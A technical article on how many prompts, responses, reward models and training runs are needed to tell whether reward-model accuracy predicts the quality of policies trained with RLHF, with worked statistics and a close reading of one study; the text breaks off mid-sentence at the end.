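# Sample size requirements for evaluating reward models against downstream policy performance

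## Accuracy, regret and the correlation between them

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgements of which responses are better, then use its scores to train a language model to produce responses that people would prefer. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is limited by the quality of the reward model. Developers usually check a reward model before using it by measuring its accuracy, the share of response comparisons in a test set that it orders correctly. This check is useful only if accuracy predicts how good the resulting language model will be. To test whether it does, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models, optimise a language model against each, and correlate the accuracies with the performance of the resulting language models. The reliability of this estimate depends on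 the number of prompts, responses, reward models and training runs used.

### Reward models and how developers use them

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction. A developer takes an existing language model and adds a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected". Under the Bradley–Terry model of preference, a judge prefers response a to response b with probability

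P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

where r is the score. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

Here, the policy is the language model that produces the responses. Two common ways to optimise it against a reward model are best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the weights over many batches of prompts. For each batch, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes responses that scored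 better than expected more probable and the others less probable, while limiting how far each update can move the policy.

Both methods require far more work than an accuracy test. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280 on 2,733 prompts, so each reward model had to score about 3.5 million responses. An accuracy test on the same prompts, with two responses each, needs 5,466 scores. Reinforcement learning requires training a policy for every reward model, and having people judge the results takes further time. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call the full procedure "prohibitively expensive". They carried it out for only nine reward models, using a related training method called direct preference optimisation, and collected 12,190 human votes to rank the resulting policies.

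However, a reward model's accuracy does not always predict how well a policy trained with it will perform. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models (language models prompted to judge responses) that have similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The policy trained with one kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, while the policy trained with the other collapsed on the same tasks even though its reward rose steadily throughout training. A single pair cannot show how often this happens, so researchers compute a correlation over many reward models.

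### Accuracy

Measuring a reward model's accuracy requires a standard of correctness. Some studies use human labels. Others use a second reward model, called the gold reward model, to stand in for true human preferences, and call the imperfect reward model under test the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold reward model because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons for training and validating proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

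Suppose a test set has m prompts with k responses to each. Every prompt then yields k(k − 1)/2 pairs of responses, and

accuracy = (pairs that the proxy orders as the gold reward model does) / (m × k(k − 1)/2).

Each prompt gives one pair when k = 2 and ten when k = 5. A proxy that scored at random would reach 50% accuracy.

Some benchmarks compute accuracy over more than two responses. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the good response above all three. Random scoring would get 25% of these prompts right, and 70% accuracy is harder to reach than it is on pairs. "Accuracy" below means accuracy on pairs unless the text says otherwise.

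### Regret and the normalised drop ratio

Regret is the gold reward that a developer loses by optimising the policy against the proxy instead of the gold reward model. Write J for the average gold reward of a policy's responses. Wen and colleagues start from a formal definition:

regret = (J(best) − J(proxy)) / (J(best) − J(worst)).

Here J(proxy) is the value of J for the policy optimised against the proxy, while "best" and "worst" are chosen from all policies within a fixed Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the initial one. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of the responses have changed. The limit matters because the amount of optimisation affects the outcome. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward first rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its starting point.

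Nobody can compute this regret directly, since the best policy is unknown and the distance is hard to hold fixed. Wen and colleagues therefore replace it with the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

NDR = (J(proxy) − J(initial)) / (J(gold) − J(initial)).

J(initial) is the average gold reward before any optimisation, and J(gold) is the average after optimising against the gold reward model with the same settings as for the proxy. (The sentence under the paper's formula lists the two optimised policies in the opposite order, but the paper's earlier definitions establish the meaning given here.) If the initial policy scores 0, the gold-optimised policy 2.0 and the proxy-optimised policy 1.2, the NDR is 0.6, which means that optimising against the proxy missed 40% of the possible gain.

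An NDR of 1 means no loss, 0 means the optimisation achieved nothing, and a negative value means it made the policy worse. In best-of-n sampling, the NDR cannot exceed 1 when both reward models choose from the same candidates, because the gold reward model always picks the candidate with the highest gold reward. The NDR can exceed 1 under PPO. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that certain errors in a proxy make gold reward rise faster by keeping the policy from settling on mediocre responses.

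Despite the name "drop ratio", a higher NDR means a smaller drop, so the NDR runs in the opposite direction to regret. Wen and colleagues report a "positive" correlation between accuracy and policy regret (a Spearman coefficient of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO), but they calculated it using the NDR, so the positive sign means that more accurate reward models led to better policies. Using 1 − NDR would have given −0.75 and −0.61. The accuracy-regret correlations below follow their sign convention, so a positive value means that higher accuracy goes with less regret.

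Shang and colleagues instead correlate accuracy with the increase in gold reward, J(proxy) − J(initial). If the gold reward model, initial policy and settings stay the same, the denominator of the NDR is the same for every proxy, so the two measures give identical correlations. They also use "regret" for a different quantity, the percentage of the best available improvement that a developer forgoes by picking the most accurate reward model on the list.

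### Three correlation coefficients

All three coefficients in common use run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association of the kind they measure.

- The Pearson correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how closely the points lie to a straight line.
- The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and N the number of items.
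- The Kendall correlation compares the items two at a time. It is the number of pairs that both quantities put in the same order, minus the number that they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs.

### The data as a table

A study of this kind produces a table with one row for each reward model and one column for each prompt.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | … | Prompt m | Policy outcome |
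|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | k scores | k scores | … | k scores | NDR from each of s runs |
| Reward model 2 | k scores | k scores | … | k scores | NDR from each of s runs |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Reward model N | k scores | k scores | … | k scores | NDR from each of s runs |

The study design has four sample sizes: m prompts, k responses per prompt, N reward models and s training runs per reward model. PPO runs with the same reward model but different random seeds produce somewhat different policies, so a careful study averages the results of several runs. Best-of-n sampling has no training run to repeat, but its candidates are also drawn at random.

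To compute the correlation from the table, the researcher first compares the scores in each cell with the gold reward model's scores for the same responses. Averaging the results along each row gives one accuracy per reward model, and averaging the s outcomes gives one NDR per reward model. Each reward model is then one point on a scatter plot, and the correlation is calculated over these N points. A study with 3,000 prompts and ten reward models therefore has ten points. Doubling m makes each accuracy estimate more precise but doesn't add points.

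Sample sizes vary considerably across published work, and N is usually much smaller than m. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) ranks 20 reward models by benchmark score and again by the quality of the responses they select in best-of-16 sampling, then computes the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Shang and colleagues trained policies with 13 reward models, three times each, so N = 13 and s = 3. Malik and colleagues used m = 1,865 prompts and compared benchmark scores with best-of-16 results for 113 reward models, but with PPO results for only 17. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each in turn as the gold model, leaving nine proxies to compare each time.

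The same coefficients are also used to score individual reward models. Wen and colleagues compute Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations between proxy and gold scores over the five responses to each prompt, average them over prompts, and use the result as a substitute for accuracy. Frick and colleagues score a reward model by how well its ranking of 20 language models correlates with the human ranking. Each of these figures describes one reward model and belongs in that model's row of the table, whereas the accuracy-regret correlation is computed across all the rows.

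### A worked example

Take four invented reward models, tested on 500 prompts with one pair of responses each.

| Reward model | Accuracy | NDR | Rank by accuracy | Rank by NDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 0.42 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 69% | 0.66 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 71% | 0.58 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 73% | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of B and C. The rank differences are 0, 1, −1 and 0, and their squares sum to 2, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8.

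Suppose the researcher had drawn a different 500 prompts and C had ordered 370 pairs correctly instead of 355, giving it a measured accuracy of 74%. C would then rank first by accuracy but still third by NDR, because the reward model and its policy would be unchanged. The squared rank differences would add up to 6, and the Spearman correlation would fall to 0.4. An equal error in the other direction would put C at 68%, below B, and the two rankings would match.

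| Measured accuracy of C | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | above 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 71% | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 74% | 0.71 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

An error of this size is not unusual. For a true accuracy of 71% and 500 independent comparisons, the standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 500), or about two percentage points. Roughly one test set in seven would therefore give an estimate that is off by three points or more in either direction. With only four rows, the Spearman coefficient moves in steps of at least 0.2, so the example exaggerates the effect that one such error would have in a larger study. The narrow gaps between the reward models are realistic, though. When Frick and colleagues tested their nine reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, seven had average accuracies between 60% and 64%, close enough for an error of one or two points to reorder most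 of them.

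## The experiment that varied the number of prompts and responses

Wen and colleagues studied how the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's regret changes with the size and make-up of the test set. They trained ten reward models, optimised a policy against each, and built many test sets with different numbers of prompts and responses. In most of their comparisons, adding responses to each prompt raised the correlation more than adding prompts did. This advantage shrank as the test sets grew, and Wen and colleagues suggested that the correlation may have an upper limit.

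### Ten reward models, each used as gold

All ten reward models started from Llama-3-instruct-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The training data came from eight public collections of preference judgements, some by people and some by AI models. Wen and colleagues kept only single-turn conversations, removed duplicate prompts and very long texts, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. This left 112,400 comparisons, and they set aside 7,052 of these for validation.

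To make the reward models differ in quality, they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a different share of the training comparisons for each model. The larger sets of flipped labels contained the smaller ones. As a result, the training sets with 0% and 15% of labels flipped differ on 15% of their labels, and sets with 10% and 20% flipped would differ on 10%. If the flips had been independent, the last two sets would have differed on 26%.

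The ten reward models have the same base model, prompts and responses, and training procedure, so the experiment isolates the effect of label errors. In practice, developers choose between reward models that also differ in size, base model and training data, and the correlation among those models could be higher or lower.

Each of the ten reward models served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. Even the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped was used as gold.

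This arrangement saves a great deal of computation. Any reward model can score the responses of any policy, so Wen and colleagues needed only ten optimised policies, one for each reward model. For example, if reward model 3 is gold and reward model 7 is the proxy, the NDR requires only the average scores that reward model 3 gives to policy 3, policy 7 and the initial policy. Swapping the roles gives a second NDR from the same policies, calculated from reward model 7's scores.

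The 90 pairs contain less information than 90 separate experiments would. If no scores are tied, swapping the proxy and gold reward models doesn't change the accuracy, so the 90 pairs have only 45 distinct accuracies. Each policy also appears in nine pairs as the proxy's policy and in nine more as the gold model's, so one unusual PPO run would affect 18 of the 90 NDRs.

### The baseline correlation

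Wen and colleagues first measured accuracy on the original response pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, coding, mathematics and safety prompts. After removing duplicates, they had 2,733 prompts with two responses each. They used the gold reward model, not the benchmark's labels, to determine which response was better. They measured regret on the same prompts, which removed one possible source of mismatch between the accuracy test and the policy's task.

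The initial policy was also Llama-3-instruct-8B, and best-of-n sampling used an n of 1,280. The PPO runs followed Gao and colleagues in setting the KL penalty to zero. This penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, so without it the policy could move any distance that raised the reward model's score.

| Agreement between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
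| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The mean reciprocal rank measures how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate proxy. For each gold model, the researcher ranks that proxy's policy among the nine policies and takes the reciprocal of the rank, which is 1 for the best policy, 1/2 for the second best, and 1/3 for the third. The table reports the average over the gold models. Picking a proxy at random would give about 0.31, so choosing by accuracy was better than chance under both methods, but the most accurate proxy was often not the best reward model.

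Accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results on all four measures. Wen and colleagues say this is because best-of-n sampling is a more local and stable form of optimisation. It can only choose among responses the initial policy already produces, whereas PPO can move the policy towards responses that were rare or absent before training.

In their abstract, Wen and colleagues call the correlation "weak". A Spearman coefficient of 0.75 would count as fairly strong in many fields, but they emphasise that reward models of similar accuracy led to policies with quite different regret.

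The PPO figure of 0.610 is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. Another table in the same paper gives a Spearman correlation of 0.484 for PPO with a KL penalty of zero, the setting used in the main experiment. Wen and colleagues do not explain the difference of 0.126, which is several times larger than any gain they obtained by adding responses to the test set.

### From two to five responses per prompt

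In the next experiment, Wen and colleagues kept all the prompts and replaced the benchmark's responses with newly sampled ones. They measured accuracy with two responses per prompt and again with five, repeating the sampling 64 times. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the reward-model measure and the NDR. Its last row uses ξ, a different measure of agreement, instead of accuracy.

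| Measure | Responses per prompt | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| ξ correlation | 5 | 0.677 | 0.688 |

Going from two to five responses per prompt raised the correlation slightly, by 0.021 for best-of-n sampling and by 0.029 for PPO. With 2,733 prompts, this step increases the number of responses from 5,466 to 13,665 and the number of comparisons tenfold, from 2,733 to 27,330.

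On average, the three extra responses per prompt corrected little more than one swap between neighbouring proxies in each ranking of nine. For nine proxies, the Spearman correlation equals 1 − Σd²/120, so a rise of 0.021 means that the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) fell by about 2.5. Correcting one swap between neighbours in an otherwise correct ranking lowers that sum by 2.

Wen and colleagues also report how much the correlation varied among the 64 test sets. With two responses per prompt, the spread was 0.039 for best-of-n sampling and 0.047 for PPO. They call it a variance, but values of this size are more plausible as standard deviations. If so, the standard error of the best-of-n average is 0.039/√64, or about 0.005, and a gain of 0.021 is unlikely to be due to chance in which responses they drew. But a researcher who builds a single test set faces the full spread of 0.039,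 almost twice the gain, so one set with two responses per prompt could easily give a higher correlation than one set with five.

The choice of responses affected the correlation more than their number did, at least for best-of-n sampling. The original RewardBench pairs gave a correlation of 0.753, compared with 0.635 for two newly sampled responses and 0.656 for five. Under PPO, the original pairs had a lower correlation than the new pairs (0.610 versus 0.642). Using five responses instead of two therefore helps when the responses come from the same source, but a five-response test set is not always better than a two-response one from a different source.

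### Other ways to score five responses

With only two responses per prompt, a reward model either orders them correctly or does not. Five responses allow finer measures, and Wen and colleagues compared several, including the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations between proxy and gold scores. When there are no ties, the Kendall correlation gives the same ranking of reward models as accuracy, because a proxy that orders a fraction *a* of the ten pairs correctly has a Kendall correlation of 2*a* − 1.

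| Measure | Calculation for one prompt with five responses |
|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | Gold reward of the proxy's favourite minus the average gold reward, divided by the same difference for the gold model's favourite |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the gold rank of the proxy's favourite |
| Normalised discounted cumulative gain | Agreement between the two rankings, with most weight on the responses that the proxy puts at the top |
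| ξ correlation | 1 − 3 × (sum of the jumps in proxy rank between neighbours in the gold ranking) / (5² − 1) |
| Expected calibration error | Gap between the accuracy that the proxy's score differences imply and its actual accuracy, calculated over pairs grouped by score difference |

The best-of-5 measure works like the NDR but uses five candidates instead of 1,280. Like the Pearson correlation, it needs numerical gold scores. A gold reward model already produces these, but human annotators usually say only which response they prefer.

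With five responses, the ranking measures consistently predicted regret better than two-response accuracy did, and ξ was generally the best predictor. Its lead over five-response accuracy was 0.021 for best-of-n sampling and 0.017 for PPO, so switching from accuracy to ξ helped about as much as adding three responses and required no new data. Picking the proxy with the highest ξ was also somewhat more reliable than picking by two-response accuracy. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.649 against 0.586 for best-of-n sampling, and 0.583 against 0.567 for PPO.

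Unlike accuracy, ξ gives a larger penalty for swapping two neighbouring responses in the middle of the ranking than at either end. Suppose five responses are arranged from worst to best by gold reward, and the proxy ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. The jumps between neighbours are 1, 2, 1 and 2, which add up to 6, so ξ = 1 − 18/24 = 0.25. If the proxy instead ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, the jumps add up to 5 and ξ is 0.375. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, because the proxy gets one of ten pairs wrong.

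ξ also has a peculiarity that makes it a risky replacement for accuracy. Perfect agreement gives four jumps of 1 and a ξ of 0.5, its maximum for five responses. A completely reversed ranking gives the same four jumps and the same 0.5. The measure was designed to detect whether one quantity depends on another in any way, including a decreasing one. This did little harm in an experiment where all the reward models learned from largely overlapping labels, but a reward model that systematically preferred bad responses could also get a high ξ.

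Expected calibration error showed no significant correlation with regret. It measures whether a reward model's score differences correspond to the right probabilities under the Bradley–Terry formula. Doubling every score changes the calibration error, but best-of-n sampling would still select the same responses.

### Equal numbers of responses

A test set with five responses per prompt takes more computation than one with two, so the comparison above does not show how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between prompts and responses. Wen and colleagues therefore held the total number of responses constant and varied the number per prompt. They chose this total because each reward model has to score every response once, so it roughly determines how much computation an accuracy test takes.

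For a fixed total of m × k responses, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to k − 1. A budget of 2,000 responses could buy any of these test sets:

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Comparisons per prompt | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 500 | 6 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 400 | 10 | 4,000 |

Lower rows of the table have fewer prompts but more comparisons. The extra comparisons may or may not make up for the lost prompts, because comparisons that share a prompt and its responses partly repeat one another, and a new prompt can expose a weakness in the reward model that the others miss.

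For each combination of total responses and k, Wen and colleagues drew 64 test sets, resampling both prompts and responses, and averaged the Spearman correlations. More responses per prompt generally gave a higher correlation than more prompts, for both best-of-n sampling and PPO. The advantage shrank as the total number of responses increased. They plot the results as curves without listing the values, so the experiment supports using more responses per prompt more clearly than it supports any particular value of k.

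They repeated the comparison with a different policy, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and adding responses still helped. This makes it less likely that the result depends on the policy and the reward models having started from the same Llama model. However, they used the same ten reward models as before.

### Equal numbers of labels

When people provide the labels, their judgements usually cost more than the computing time. Wen and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with a fixed number of pairwise judgements. They simulated the annotators by dividing the difference between the gold reward model's scores by a parameter β and applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the result. A smaller β means the annotators make fewer mistakes. They set β to 0.5, so the simulated annotator picks the better response 88% of the time when the gold scores differ by 1, 73% of the time when they differ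 by 0.5, and 55% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

A sorting algorithm then used these judgements to rank the responses to each prompt. Sorting takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair because some comparisons follow from others. If a beats b and b beats c, nobody needs to compare a with c. Five responses form ten pairs, but an efficient algorithm can sort them with seven judgements.

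Even with sorting, adding responses per prompt reduces the number of prompts more than it does when the total number of responses is fixed. With two responses per prompt, a budget of 1,400 judgements covers 1,400 prompts and yields 1,400 ordered pairs. With five responses, each prompt takes seven judgements, so the same budget covers only 200 prompts and yields 2,000 ordered pairs. The number of prompts falls by a factor of seven, while the number of pairs rises by less than half. In the earlier comparison, the same change cut the prompts by a factor of 2.5 and quadrupled the pairs.

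Mistakes can also spread during sorting. One wrong judgement can place a response on the wrong side of several others that no annotator directly compared it with, whereas it makes only one pair wrong when each prompt has two responses.

Despite these disadvantages, more responses per prompt still gave a higher correlation for best-of-n sampling. The PPO results did not follow this pattern, and Wen and colleagues say only that "different trends are observed". The experiment therefore does not support their recommendation of more responses over more prompts for someone who pays for human labels and intends to train with PPO.

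Wen and colleagues leave out the exception in their slides for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. They write that, with a fixed budget, adding responses is more effective than adding prompts, but they don't distinguish between a budget of responses and a budget of labels, or between best-of-n sampling and PPO.

The simulation also depends on the chosen β. With a β of 0.5, the simulated annotators make few mistakes if gold scores typically differ by 2, but many if they typically differ by 0.2. The typical difference may vary among the ten gold models, because a reward model trained on more flipped labels tends to learn smaller score differences. The same β would then produce more annotator mistakes for some gold models than for others.

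### The suggested upper limit

Wen and colleagues observed that the advantage of more responses over more prompts decreases as the total number of responses grows. They write that this is "possibly due to an upper bound" in the correlation between regret and measured accuracy, but they do not give a value for the bound. Their slides do not mention the bound.

If the correlation has an upper limit, both ways of enlarging a test set eventually bring it close to that limit, so the difference between them should shrink and then disappear. The shrinking difference does not show what sets the limit, which could be a weakness of accuracy as a predictor or a feature of this particular experiment.

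In an appendix, Wen and colleagues extend the comparison to larger test sets. Their collection has 2,733 prompts, so a test set with two responses per prompt uses every prompt and contains 5,466 responses. Larger test sets can only add responses to the same prompts. A set of 10,932 responses, for instance, has four per prompt. The results at the upper end of the range therefore show the effect of adding responses to a fixed collection of prompts, but not whether several thousand new prompts would have raised the correlation further.

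The repeated sampling is similarly limited because large test sets drawn from one fixed pool overlap heavily. If each test set contains half of the prompts, drawn without repeats, any two share about half of their prompts on average. If each contains all 2,733, they differ only in their responses. The correlations from repeated draws will then be close together partly because the draws share much of the same material. Wen and colleagues show 95% confidence intervals based on 64 draws per point for the comparisons with equal numbers of responses and with equal numbers of labels. When describing the sampling procedure, they do not say whether they used the same number of draws for the extension to larger test sets.

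The intervals also reflect only variation in the test set. Once the scores are stored, redrawing a test set requires only new averages and a new correlation. Redrawing the other parts would have meant training reward models again, running PPO again, or generating and scoring millions of new best-of-n candidates. Wen and colleagues did none of this, so the same ten reward models and ten policies underlie every point on a given curve. Any error in a policy's measured NDR stayed the same in all 64 draws and at every test-set size. A narrow interval around a flat stretch of the curve therefore means that other test sets from this pool would give nearly the same correlation for these ten reward models, but the curve for a different ten might level off at another height.

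## How prompts and responses reduce the error in measured accuracy

A reward model's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy because a test set contains only a sample of the possible prompts and responses. Wen and colleagues studied the effects of this error by redrawing test sets many times. A researcher can also calculate the size of the error in advance, and work out whether new prompts or extra responses to existing prompts would reduce it more.

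### One comparison per prompt

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population. A reward model's true accuracy *a* is then the share of comparisons it would order correctly across that whole population. Suppose a test set has m independently drawn prompts with one pair of responses each. Every comparison comes out right with probability *a*, so it has a variance of *a*(1 − *a*). Averaging m independent comparisons divides the variance by m, which gives

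standard error of accuracy = √(*a*(1 − *a*) / m).

For a true accuracy of 70%, the errors in percentage points are:

| Prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | ± 9.0 |
| 500 | 2.0 | ± 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | ± 2.8 |
| 2,733 | 0.9 | ± 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ± 0.9 |

Halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

The intervals in the table extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the accuracy. This rule assumes that the error follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For data of this kind they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval,

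(â + z²/2m ± z√(â(1 − â)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m),

where â is the measured accuracy and z is 1.96. The Wilson interval lies closer to 50% than the simple one. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a score of 88% on 30 observations has a simple interval of 76.3% to 99.6% and a Wilson interval of 71.9% to 95.5%. For an accuracy near 70% on several hundred prompts the two are almost identical, so the choice matters mainly for small categories within a benchmark.

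*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model prefers the response that fits a particular user's stated preferences. It has roughly 770 to 1,070 response pairs in each of three subject areas. The paper reports Wilson intervals for six reward models, which extend about three percentage points either side of the measured accuracy. Only the larger gaps between models are statistically robust, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the rankings are robust. On lifestyle prompts, the weakest reward model scored 58.9%, and its interval lies entirely below those of the other five. Three others scored 70.6%, 71.0% and 71.8%, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

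### Comparing reward models on the same prompts

Two reward models tested on the same prompts share part of their error, so they can differ detectably even when their confidence intervals overlap. If the test set happens to contain unusually many hard prompts, both models score too low, but the gap between them changes much less. An equal shift in every reward model's accuracy does not change the correlation between accuracy and regret.

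To find the error that remains, give each prompt a score of +1 if only reward model A orders its pair correctly, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Let q_A and q_B be the shares of prompts that score +1 and −1. The average score is the gap in accuracy, δ = q_A − q_B. The average squared score is q = q_A + q_B, the share of prompts that exactly one of the two judges correctly. The variance of a single score is therefore q − δ², as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, also shows, and

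standard error of the gap = √((q − δ²) / m).

Suppose reward model A's accuracy is 75% and reward model B's is 70%, with only A correct on 12.5% of prompts and only B correct on 7.5%. If both are tested on the same 500 prompts, the standard error of the accuracy gap is 2.0 points. If each had its own 500 prompts, the two variances would add and the standard error would be 2.8 points. Reducing it to 2.0 points would then take about 1,000 prompts per model.

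The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to separate two reward models. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The gap must then equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for m, and dropping δ² because it is small compared with q, gives

m ≈ 7.85 × q / δ².

If one reward model is correct and the other is wrong on 20% of prompts, detecting a 5-point gap in accuracy takes about 630 prompts, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,900.

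| Prompts that only one reward model judges correctly | 5-point gap | 2-point gap | 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 2,000 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 630 | 3,900 | 15,700 |
| 30% | 940 | 5,900 | 23,500 |

A disagreement rate of 20% is plausible. Wang measured the paired variance for more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found it was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them, or 0.20 at an accuracy of 72%. The data come from language models answering questions, though, and reward models trained on nearly the same labels may disagree less often.

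On the society and culture prompts in Ma and colleagues' benchmark, two reward models scored 75.2% and 72.0%, and their intervals overlap. If exactly one of the two models was correct on 20% of the 1,074 pairs, the gap is 2.3 standard errors, which is significant. If that share was 30%, the gap is 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance. Detecting the 0.8-point gap between the top two models on lifestyle prompts would take about 25,000 prompts, assuming a 20% share.

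Miller gives a more general formula that also covers random variation in the answers:

m = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores, σ² is the variance from sampling a model's answers, and K is the number of answers sampled per question. The two σ² terms add up because each language model writes its own answers. Reward models score the same responses as one another, so they share some of this variation too, and it cancels. (Miller's worked example arrives at 969 questions for a 3-point gap by using a paired variance of 1/9. The stated correlation of 0.5 actually implies 1/12, which gives about 730.)

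### More than two responses per prompt

Response pairs from the same prompt are not independent. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 18,000 pairs from 3,197 prompts, or between five and six pairs per prompt. For an accuracy of 75%, treating every pair as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 points. If the reward model always ranked either all or none of a prompt's pairs correctly, the standard error would depend only on the number of prompts and would be 0.8 points. The true figure lies between the two. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which include the covariances between related questions. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, this correction tripled the standard error.

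Statisticians call an average over all pairs in a sample a U-statistic. With k responses to a prompt, the reward model's accuracy on that prompt is an average over k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. If the responses are independent draws from one source, three quantities determine its variance:

- V_prompt is the covariance between two comparisons that share a prompt but no response. It is positive if the reward model is more accurate on some prompts than on others.
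- V_response is the extra covariance between two comparisons that also share a response. A response that the reward model badly overrates, for example, tends to spoil several comparisons at once.
- V_pair is the variation peculiar to one pair of responses.

A comparison involves one prompt, two responses and one pair, so its variance is *a*(1 − *a*) = V_prompt + 2V_response + V_pair.

Averaging over the comparisons for one prompt has a different effect on each part. V_prompt stays the same, because every comparison has the same prompt. Each response takes part in k − 1 of the k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so its effect has a weight of 2/k in the average. Together the k responses contribute k × (2/k)² × V_response, or 4V_response/k. The pair effects are uncorrelated, so averaging divides V_pair by the number of comparisons. Over m independent prompts,

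variance of accuracy = (1/m) × [V_prompt + 4V_response/k + 2V_pair/(k(k − 1))].

More responses shrink the last two terms towards zero, but only new prompts reduce V_prompt/m. The formula also applies to the gap between two reward models if the +1, 0 and −1 scores replace the right-or-wrong scores. The components then describe how the gap varies, and V_prompt + 2V_response + V_pair equals q − δ².

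### Dividing 5,000 responses

For a fixed total of T responses, m is T/k, and the formula becomes

variance of accuracy = (1/T) × [k × V_prompt + 4V_response + 2V_pair/(k − 1)].

Raising k increases the first term, reduces the last, and leaves the middle term unchanged. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar result for repeated calls to a language-model judge, where part of the noise depends only on the total number of calls and another part falls with more repeats per item.

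Suppose the accuracy is 70%, so that the variance of one comparison is 0.21, and that this consists of V_prompt = 0.04, V_response = 0.02 and V_pair = 0.13. These values are invented. With 5,000 responses, they give:

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Comparisons | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 7,500 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 500 | 22,500 | 1.01 |

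Going from two responses per prompt to five quadruples the number of comparisons but cuts the standard error by only a tenth, because the 10,000 comparisons are dependent and give about as much precision as 3,000 independent ones. When prompts vary more, five responses can give a larger error than two. If V_prompt were 0.08 and V_pair 0.09, the standard error would be 1.02 points with five responses and 0.92 with two. Five responses give a smaller standard error only when V_prompt is less than half of V_pair.

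Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best number of responses for a fixed total:

k = 1 + √(2V_pair / V_prompt).

This is about 3.5 for the values in the table, and three and four responses give almost the same error.

Prompts may also have a cost of their own, for instance if experts have to write them. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a response, each prompt with its k responses costs c + k, and the best k minimises

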